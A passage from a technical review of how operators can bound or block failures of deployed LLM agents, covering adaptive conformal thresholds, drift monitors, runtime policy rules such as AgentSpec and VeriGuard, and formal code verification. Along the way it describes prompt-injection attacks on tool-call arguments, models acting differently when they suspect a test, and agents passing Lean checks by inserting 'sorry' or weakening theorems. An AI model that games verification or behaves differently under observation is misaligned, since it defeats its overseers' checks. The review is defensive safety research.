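| One fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Separate budgets by role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

An operator might reasonably prefer the fixed threshold under these conditions, although it has no certificate. The replay also can't show how an agent would have reacted to a blocked call.

The stricter version's weakest assumption is that arguments with the same role are independent, which may be false when several come from one run. The measured rate also depends on how common attacks are, and 85% to 94% of the targets in these tests were attacked. The guarantee covers only argument values, so an agent that chose the wrong tool or paid before verifying the customer's identity could still pass every check.

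Rahman and colleagues also tested attacks that avoid copying the attacker's text word for word, which makes them harder to detect. After recalibration with new labels, every score they tried kept failures among targets at or below 0.06%, but the scores differed in how many harmless arguments the software blocked or changed. With a score whose AUC was 0.39, worse than guessing, the software interfered with 84% of them. It interfered with 77% using a score with an AUC of 0.74, and with 38% using one with an AUC of 0.76. This last score compares each run with a copy that contains no attack, which an operator wouldn't have. Since two scores with almost the same AUC can differ this much at the threshold in use, an operator should compare how much each one withholds at the chosen target.

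## When the users, the tools or the model change

The limits and thresholds in the last two sections come from past runs and hold only if future runs are similar. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, finds this assumption hard to justify for a language model in use, because users adapt to earlier replies, the documents the model searches change, and developers update the model.

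Some changes affect what the agent receives. When a shop expands abroad, its agent gets requests in a new language. The shop may also rewrite its returns policy or switch to another payment service. In an earlier example, an unchanged agent's risk rose from 3.9% to 15.5% only because users sent more difficult requests. A model update changes the agent's outputs even for identical requests, and a new instruction or temperature setting can do the same.

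Failure rates can also rise because some people search for failures. Once a customer finds a phrase that gets an undeserved refund, they can repeat it and post it online. A failure that used to affect one request in 100,000 may then affect one in 100.

Testing can also change how a model behaves. Some models say they suspect they are being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test runs differ from its real runs from the start, and a larger test doesn't remove the difference.

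### Adjusting the threshold after each run

Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the threshold while the system is in use. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) developed the method for prediction ranges, such as one that should contain a stock's volatility on 90% of days. The next range widens after a miss and narrows slightly after a hit. In the paper's tests on the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ranges with a fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges still contained the volatility on close to 90% of days.

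Kotte applies the idea to releasing outputs. Here λ is the score an output must reach for release, and the paper gives the update as

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}+\gamma(\alpha-\text{loss}_t).$$

The loss is 1 if the software released a bad output in run t, and 0 if the output was good or the software withheld it. The step size γ determines how far the threshold moves.

The sign is wrong for this kind of threshold. After a failure, α − 1 is negative, so λ falls and the next output needs a lower score. Gibbs and Candès use the same sign correctly, because they adjust an error allowance, which should shrink after a mistake. For a minimum score, the rule should be

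$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}+\gamma(\text{loss}_t-\alpha).$$

Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and λ starts at 0.60. With the corrected rule, a released failure raises λ by 0.09, and any other run lowers it by 0.01.

| Run | Score | Output | Corrected rule | New λ | Rule as printed | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | Good | Release | 0.59 | Release | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Bad | Release | 0.68 | Release | 0.52 |
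| 3 | 0.65 | Bad | Withhold | 0.67 | Release | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.81 | Good | Release | 0.66 | Release | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.70 | Bad | Release | 0.75 | Release | 0.35 |

The corrected rule withholds the bad output in run 3 because of the failure in run 2. The printed rule releases all three bad outputs, and its threshold ends much lower than it started.

### What the rule promises

Adding up the corrected updates over T runs gives

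$$\text{average loss}=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\gamma T}.$$

If the maximum score is 1, the software releases nothing when λ is above 1, so λ starts to fall. It can therefore never exceed 1 by more than one step, and the average loss is at most α + (1 + γ − λ₀)/(γT). In the example, this bound is 10.5% after 1,000 runs. The bound holds however the users, the tools or the model change.

The printed rule satisfies a similar equation only while λ stays within its permitted range. λ tends to leave that range because each failure makes further failures more likely.

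The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the next run can still fail, and failures can cluster. Suppose an update makes every output bad while the outputs' scores stay near 1. Starting from λ = 0.60, the corrected rule releases about five failures before it stops if γ = 0.1, and about 45 if γ = 0.01. A larger γ makes the rule react faster but also makes the threshold swing more in normal use.

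The rule also treats α as a target, not only as a maximum. During a period without failures, it lowers the threshold after every run until failures return. This may be acceptable when a failure means a misfiled ticket, but not when it means a deleted database.

The feedback also has to be prompt and correct. A bank may learn only weeks later that a refund went to an impostor, and until then the rule counts that run as a success and lowers the threshold. If reviewers miss 30% of failures and the rule steers the recorded failure rate toward 10%, the true rate is about 14%.

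A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods and doesn't require the size of the change to be known in advance, but it still relies on feedback.

### Abrupt and gradual change in Kotte's tests

Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The tests went from news articles to social media or Wikipedia for finding names in text, and from trivia to Google queries for answering questions. The target was for at most 10% of released outputs to be bad. A fixed threshold missed this target on 14 of 16 transfers, and the adaptive rule also missed it on 14 at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. At a step size of 0.01, the two transfers that met the target released almost no outputs.

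The models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, so by the abstention floor any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs to meet the target. The adaptive rule also aims at a different target. Like conformal risk control, it limits released failures as a share of all requests. Correcting the sign would therefore probably not have made many of the transfers meet the original target.

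But the results also suggest that the experiments used the rule as printed. In 8 of the 16 transfers, the software withheld 10% of the outputs or less, which is very little given the error rates. In one of these transfers, with a small Qwen model on social media text, it withheld 1%, and the released outputs had an average loss of 53%. Over the 1,287 texts in that dataset, the corrected rule would have kept the average loss per request below about 18%, unless nearly every output had the highest possible score. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the corrected rule handles abrupt change.

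The adaptive rule did much better under gradual change. When Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of a dataset and tested on the later part, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases, and the adaptive rule missed it in one. As difficult examples gradually became up to three times as common, the fixed threshold's misses rose from 8% to 56% of cases, while the adaptive rule's stayed below 12%.

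Gradual change is easier to handle, probably because the threshold has time to adjust. However, Kotte does not report how much the software withheld in these tests. The rule as printed raises the threshold whenever released failures are rare, so it can end up meeting the target by releasing almost nothing.

### Limits that hold at any time

An operator who recalculates an ordinary 95% limit after every run will eventually get one that is wrong. An anytime-valid limit has a wider margin, so that the limits calculated after each run are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator can therefore check the limit continuously and stop at any time.

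Kotte tried a monitor of this kind on the same 16 transfers. For each possible threshold, the monitor keeps an anytime-valid upper limit on the average risk of all outputs so far whose scores reached that threshold, and it releases an output only at a threshold whose limit is below the target. It certified none of the transfers and released nothing, so it had no violations. Where the target was reachable, it released 65% of one model's outputs on a data-extraction task, all of them correct, and 97% of the outputs on a name-finding task with a 40% target.

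The monitor needs labels for the outputs it withholds as well as those it releases. Kotte proves that without labels for withheld outputs, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee a limit on the failure rate among released outputs when conditions can change arbitrarily, because the first released output could be bad. Labels that arrive after release would not prevent that either. The monitor limits a different average, which includes outputs it labelled but never released. After 1,000 good outputs, a sudden change could cause dozens of released failures before that average exceeded 10%.

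*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average risk since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the risk measured before deployment, plus a tolerance. The limits are anytime-valid, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs. To save work, people label only a few outputs in each period and a model labels many more. The method then uses the human labels to correct the model's average error.

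The guarantee limits false alarms but not delay, so the alarm can take a long time to sound after a long good record. If the risk is 2% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 10%, the average since deployment takes another 600 steps to pass 5%. An operator who knows about a change should restart the average. *CENTRY* (2026) also points out that an alarm from such a monitor doesn't identify the cause.

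### Weighting similar past runs

If conditions have changed only partly, some past runs may still be informative. ToolChain-CRC, the method by Opoku and Banahene that scores whole trajectories, gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. It describes each run by features such as the request, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. A past run at distance $d_i$ from the current one gets the weight

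$$w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/h}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/h}},$$

where h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose five past runs are at distances 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3, and h = 1. Their weights are 40.5%, 40.5%, 14.9%, 2% and 2%. The effective sample size is 2.8, so the five labelled runs give the operator about as much information as three equally weighted runs would.

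The effective sample size shows how evenly the weights are spread, not how close the past runs are. If all five distances were larger by 10, the weights would be the same and so would the 2.8, although none of the runs would resemble the current one. The method's guarantee therefore has two margins. One is for sampling error:

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where m is the number of thresholds the software considers. The other grows with the distance between past and current runs, and with how fast the risk can change over that distance, which the operator has to estimate.

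Both margins were large in the tests. In the test with an 8% target described earlier, the effective sample size averaged 321. At that size, with δ = 0.05 and four or more candidate thresholds, ε alone exceeds 8 percentage points, so no threshold can satisfy the theorem. The 5.5% risk measured in that test is therefore not certified. In another test, the effective sample size was about 705, but the two margins together had a median of 67.5 percentage points. The measured risk in that test was only 0.3% because the software withheld 97.7% of the results.

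Opoku and Banahene present the combined margin as a warning sign, not a certificate, and recommend withholding more or collecting new runs when it is large. That seems the right use for it. The weighting has less support, because a fixed threshold on the trajectory score already met the 8% target in all of their other comparisons.

### Zhang and Kang's sliding window

Zhang and Kang propose a certificate that follows recent results. After each run, the software takes the 95% quantile of the last 100 risk scores, $q_t$, and updates the limit by

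$$\hat R_t=0.8\,\hat R_{t-1}+0.2\,q_t.$$

With yes-or-no failures, the quantile is 0 if at most five of the last 100 runs failed, and 1 otherwise. Smoothing turns these zeros and ones into numbers that look like risks but aren't limits on the failure rate.

The coding agent failed in 14.3% of runs. At that rate, more than 99% of windows contain at least six failures, so the limit should stay close to 1, but the paper gives 0.158. For the web-browsing agent, which failed in 9.0% of runs, the formula should give about 0.9 on average, but the paper gives 0.106.

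The formula is more dangerous for a better agent. If an agent's true risk is 3%, most windows contain five failures or fewer. Even a limit that starts at 1 falls below 3% after 16 updates from such windows and keeps falling toward zero.

An operator could instead apply the exact binomial bound to the last 100 runs. With 14 failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 21%. This assumes that the runs are independent and took place under the same conditions. An operator who checks the bound continuously needs an anytime-valid version.

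### What to redo after a change

Some thresholds still work after a change without being adjusted. Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of tool-call argument and tested these thresholds on unfamiliar tools, with a target failure rate of 2%. The failure rate was at most 1.5% across all 24 combinations of model and tool set. When attackers stopped leaving the harmful value word for word in the text, a simpler method with a single threshold failed 4.8% of the time on average and 60% in the worst case. As the detector's scores became gradually noisier, the single threshold's failure rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, while recalibrating at each stage kept the rate at 0.5% or less.

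An operator can't easily know in advance which changes will invalidate a threshold. Rahman and colleagues therefore use the word "certificate" only when conditions are unchanged or the operator has recalibrated on labelled data from the new conditions. The work required depends on what changed.

| Change | What the operator has to redo |
|---|---|
| More requests of a known, difficult kind | Re-estimate the mix of requests; the failure rates for each kind may still hold |
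| New users, languages or tasks | Label a new sample of real runs, then recompute the limit and threshold |
| A tool or document | Rerun every test that uses it and drop the old runs that relied on it |
| The model, its instructions or its sampling settings | Repeat the whole test, because the old runs came from a different agent |
| A new kind of attack | Add the attack to the tests and recalibrate; a sample of ordinary requests may not contain it |
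| A model that recognizes tests | Label random runs from real use |
| The judge | Compare its verdicts with human labels again |

A certificate should name the versions of the model, instructions, tools and documents it covers. It should lapse as soon as any of them changes or a monitor raises an alarm. Xie likewise suggests that operators may have to suspend old guarantees after detecting a change and then rebuild them.

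An expiry date is also useful, because a provider can update a model without notice and users change gradually. Suppose an operator labels 100 random runs a week and raises an alarm at five or more failures. If the true risk is 1.5%, this rule causes about one false alarm a year. If the risk rises to 5%, the alarm has a 56% chance of going off each week, so the operator will usually notice within two weeks. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for months.

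A stricter certificate takes more runs to replace when it lapses. An operator can repeat the about 300 clean runs needed for a 1% limit after every model update, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 runs, and many operators would not finish labelling them before the next update.

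## Checking each output instead of bounding the average

A certified 1% limit still allows ten failures in every 1,000 runs, and it no longer holds if the model or the users change. A check on each output gives a different kind of guarantee. Suppose a shop's payment software refuses every refund unless the log contains a successful identity check for that customer. The agent may still try to pay an impostor, but the software will block the payment regardless of what the model generates, even if the shop later switches models.

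Such a guarantee needs a rule precise enough for a program to apply. Code allows the strongest guarantee, because a mathematical proof can cover a program's behavior on every possible input. A tool call has a name and arguments, so software can check it against rules before running it. Most conversation has no formal specification, because nobody knows how to define "misleading" mathematically.

### Proving that code is correct

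Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of numbers. The result has to be in ascending order, and it has to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. In Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, the specification takes two lines:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
  (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

Both properties are necessary, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

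Suppose the function sorts everything after the first number, then inserts that number just before the first item that is at least as large. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already sorted. If the function sorts every list of length n correctly, it also sorts every list of length n + 1 correctly, because the insertion keeps the order and adds exactly one number. The agent writes this argument in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The agent may need a hundred attempts, but the kernel rejects any wrong proof.

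An agent can still pass Lean's check without proving the intended theorem. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof, so an incomplete proof can compile. An agent could also weaken the theorem or add an axiom that makes it easier to prove. The operator therefore has to fix the theorem statement in advance and reject files that contain `sorry` or unapproved axioms.

### How much code current systems can prove

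*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) tested ordinary language models on thousands of formal specifications, asking for code and a proof that the code met each one. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust code) and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof.

A year later, small tasks of this kind are nearly solved. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built EasyProver, a system around Claude Fable 5 with no extra training. For each of the 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark, it proved either the required statement or its negation. The best result in the original 2025 VERINA paper was 4.9%. On 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects, EasyProver produced 588 proofs and 9 refutations.

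Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test from competitive programming problems. A model wrote solutions in Rust, a tool translated them into Lean, and another model wrote statements about what each program should do. Proofs about such programs must show that no sum overflows, no index is out of bounds and every loop ends. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, including 66.7% of those for easy problems and 37.6% of those for hard ones.

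Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them. But an operator who released only proved code would probably have to withhold many correct programs too. The proofs are also about the Lean translation, not the Rust program that runs. Ganguly and colleagues checked that both versions agreed on the same test inputs, which is good evidence but not a proof.

### Weaker checks on C++ code

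Most software has no proof of correctness, and developers rely on weaker automatic checks. *The Illusion of Safety*, from July 2026, applied four kinds of check to 8,918 C++ programs for 851 competitive programming tasks. Three open-weight models each wrote three programs per task, and the study also included up to two human solutions per task.

| Check | How it works | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
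|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Compare the output with the right answer | 81% | 25% |
| Static analysis (Cppcheck) | Looks for suspicious patterns without running the code | 34–46% | 45% |
| Sanitizers | Run the program on test inputs and report memory errors and overflows | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checking | Searches all inputs for a violation, up to ten passes through each loop | 56.9% | 60.1% |

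The last row covers only the 39.9% of programs for which the model checker reached a verdict. For the rest, it mostly ran out of time or could not read the code.

The sanitizers and the model checker both flagged only 120 of the 1,817 programs that at least one of them flagged. The model checker checks every possible input, including ones the task rules out, so many of its alarms are for inputs that should never occur. In one program, it found an overflow that occurs only if the number of items is about minus two billion.

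The model checker also passed 99 programs in which the sanitizers found a real error. In one, a counter overflows after about two billion loop iterations, but the model checker examined only ten. A pass from a bounded checker is therefore much weaker than a proof like the one for the sorting function.

Overall, the sanitizers flagged a larger share of AI programs than human ones, and the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how many tests each program passed. Few operators would release a program that fails its tests, however, and among programs that passed them all, the sanitizers flagged 1.8% of the AI programs and 3.6% of the human ones. This reversal doesn't show that AI code is safer, because the AI programs that passed every test are a small group and probably solve easier tasks.

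Across the three attempts per task, each model's sanitizer rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points, which the study takes as evidence that the rate is a stable property of the model. But a steady average doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time. The models tested were older open-weight ones, and the study makes no claim about frontier models.

### Rules for tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules that software applies while an agent runs. A rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. A shop could write part of its refund policy like this:

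```
rule @identity_before_refund
trigger pay_refund
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A developer writes `identity_verified`, a short function that can search the whole record of the run so far. With several such functions, the shop could enforce the refund example's full state machine.

The software can apply rules before an action, after its result arrives or when the agent finishes. If all of a rule's conditions hold, the software can stop the run, ask the user, have the model reconsider or carry out a preset action.

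In some categories, an agent controlling a simulated household robot without the rules completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop. With the rules, it completed none, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a run took 10 to 25 seconds. In a test with a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection.

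Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the benchmarks, so the results show that the rules work on anticipated hazards. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the remaining risky code. Some of o1's rules protected only the files named in the examples. Another banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

### Proving the policy itself

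In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a written policy into a Python function and a list of formal constraints. A program verifier then proves that the function satisfies the constraints. During a run, the function approves or rejects each action before it takes effect.

The researchers tried several responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on a benchmark of attacks such as prompt injection. Without any attack, the agent completed 61.7% of its tasks.

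| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The choice of response thus mattered a great deal for usefulness, while the formal proof seems to have mattered less. Asking a language model whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, though the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks had apparently fallen to zero before they added the proof.

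VeriGuard also blocks some permitted actions. In a test of access rules for web agents with GPT-4o, it caught 99% of violations, but the rules allowed about 9% of the actions it blocked.

The proof covers only the policy function. A language model still has to read the agent's messages and fill in the function's arguments, such as who the user is and what the action would do. If the model misreads the messages, a verified function can approve the wrong action. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a person has to check whether the constraints match the intended policy.

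### Later systems and false alarms

*NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model only in advance, to turn a written policy into rules. Each decision then takes about 3 microseconds and requires no model calls. Using a language model to judge the same kind of decision took 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforces the shop and airline policies of τ²-bench. The shop policies depend on the state of an order, which the software can look up. Some airline policies are harder to turn into rules because they depend on the customer's reason for cancelling, which the software has to extract from the conversation.

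*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks before tool calls can also raise task success, because a forbidden change may leave the database in a state the agent can't recover from.

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence of ordinary calls, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Reading a customer file and sending an email are each normal, but sending an email right after reading the file may be a leak. Rules about whole sequences can catch this, but they can be hard to make precise. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which general-purpose rules flagged about 70% of attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, such rules would raise more than 400 false alarms for every attack they catch. A shop's own rule about refunds should do much better, because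 it applies to a specific action with a clear condition.

Only a little of what a conversational agent says can be checked this way. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* describes TemporalGuard, which converts each message into simple statements and checks rules about their order. A bank could require that "the customer is identified" comes before "the reply contains a balance". But the check must first determine whether a reply contains a balance. Searching for numbers would miss "you have just enough for the rent", and a language model used instead would have its own failure rate.

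### Calculating the probability of a bad response

Where no rule can block a bad output, it may still be possible to calculate its probability directly. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for a single prompt, using the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token. Their method builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, a fixed program labels it good or bad. If V is the total probability of the responses labelled bad so far, and U is the total probability of everything unfinished or unlabelled, the risk R for that prompt satisfies

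$$V \le R \le V + U.$$

Take the password function again, and suppose the response ends with the name of the hash function. At temperature 1, scrypt has a probability of 70.5%. Once the program has labelled scrypt good, the risk is between 0 and 29.5%. After it labels pbkdf2_hmac good, the risk is between 0 and 3.5%, and after it labels md5 bad, the risk is exactly 3.5%. These limits involve no sampling, so they need no δ.

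The number of possible responses multiplies with each token, so Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens. At 32 tokens, each prompt took about two minutes on one or two high-end GPUs. The tests used five open-weight models and covered leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. The gap between the upper and lower limits on the risk was often large. It averaged 29 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B on toxic text, so the method is far from certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000.

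The paper's comparison of BEAVER with sampling is somewhat misleading. BEAVER proved that Gemma had more than a 10% chance of a toxic response on 281 of 300 prompts, while the sampling method proved this for only 52. But the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the exact probabilities of the responses it drew. The same computing budget is enough for about 78 full responses. If 68% of them were toxic, which is the average lower limit for Gemma, the ordinary binomial bound would easily show with 99.9% confidence that the risk is above 10%. BEAVER's advantage on such prompts is that it makes this certain.

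The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and its bounds hold only at temperature 1. An operator who wants a bound that covers all users still has to sample prompts, which reintroduces sampling error. The method is even harder to apply to tool-using agents, because the model's probabilities don't determine what a tool will return.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

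Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, bound the probability of an off-topic response whatever the user writes. They train a small guide model, G, only on text about the permitted subject. The main model, L, generates a response y of N tokens to the prompt x. The software releases y only if

$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

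The guarantee follows almost immediately. If y fails the test for a given prompt, the software never releases it. If y passes, each attempt produces it with probability L(y | x), which is at most 2^(kN) G(y). Over T attempts, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most

$$T\cdot 2^{kN}\,G(y).$$

This limit does not depend on the prompt x, so no prompt can raise it. Suppose a health chatbot is about to give 20 tokens of advice on tax fraud, and the guide model assigns each token a probability of 1 in 64. With k = 5 and one attempt, the limit is 2^100 × 2^−120, or about one in a million.

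However, the limit applies to one exact text. The same advice can be worded in millions of ways, and the limits for all of them may add up to more than 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate this total, so they report the highest limit among a finite set of off-topic responses. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot goes off topic at most once in 100,000 replies.

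In a medical test with a certificate of 10⁻⁵, the software rejected 15% of suitable responses, and the score on a set of medical questions fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%. The guide model also does not take the question into account. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax reports, but could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide model cannot reliably distinguish good medical advice from bad, so the method limits the subject of a reply but not its accuracy.

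### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to formal checks is that a proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Suppose someone had written the second sorting property as "every number in the input appears in the output, and every number in the output appears in the input". A function that removes duplicates, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], satisfies this, and Lean would accept the proof. On a payroll, the function would drop one of two employees with the same salary.

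Such mistakes are common even in specifications written by experts. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks with human-written specifications in Lean, and found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Another 13 tasks had more than one defensible reading. In 15 of the faulty specifications, the writer required "P and Q" where the task called for "if P, then Q". Claude Opus 4.6 still wrote programs for 34 of the faulty specifications and proved that the programs met them, so a successful proof does not show that the specification is right.

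Another risk is that a specification written by a model may not match the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement and code that did not meet it. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. In some cases the specification described what the faulty code did, so the verifier accepted the code.

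Unstated requirements are harder to find than errors. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy a specification with a program whose running time grows exponentially, because the specification did not mention speed. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an encryption library whose running time reveals the secret key. A proof can rule this out only if the specification requires the running time to be independent of the key. The weakness families that depend on unstated policy, such as which files a server may read, have the same problem.

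Defenders of formal verification reply that a short specification is much easier to review than long code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects people to state the properties they want and stop reading generated code, much as they don't read compiler output today. The sorting example supports this, because the same two lines would also specify Heapsort, a faster and more complicated method that *WybeCoder* (2026) reports verifying.

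CLEVER's specifications were also short, but half of them were arguably wrong. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) adds that few engineers have training in formal specification. The reply is stronger if other models help with the review. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 independently flagged the benchmark's specification as faulty in 76 and 62, respectively, of the 81 tasks that the audit found faulty. The reply is also stronger for properties that many programs share, such as never reading outside a list, because experts can write these once and check them carefully.

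Unstated requirements are also a problem for statistical bounds, which need a risk function too. But a person who labels sampled runs can notice a failure that no rule mentions. Claude Haiku's false police tip broke none of its written instructions, yet anyone who read it would have labeled it a failure. An operator can therefore block the failures it can describe, have people read a random sample of the remaining runs, and write a new rule when they find a failure that no existing rule covers.
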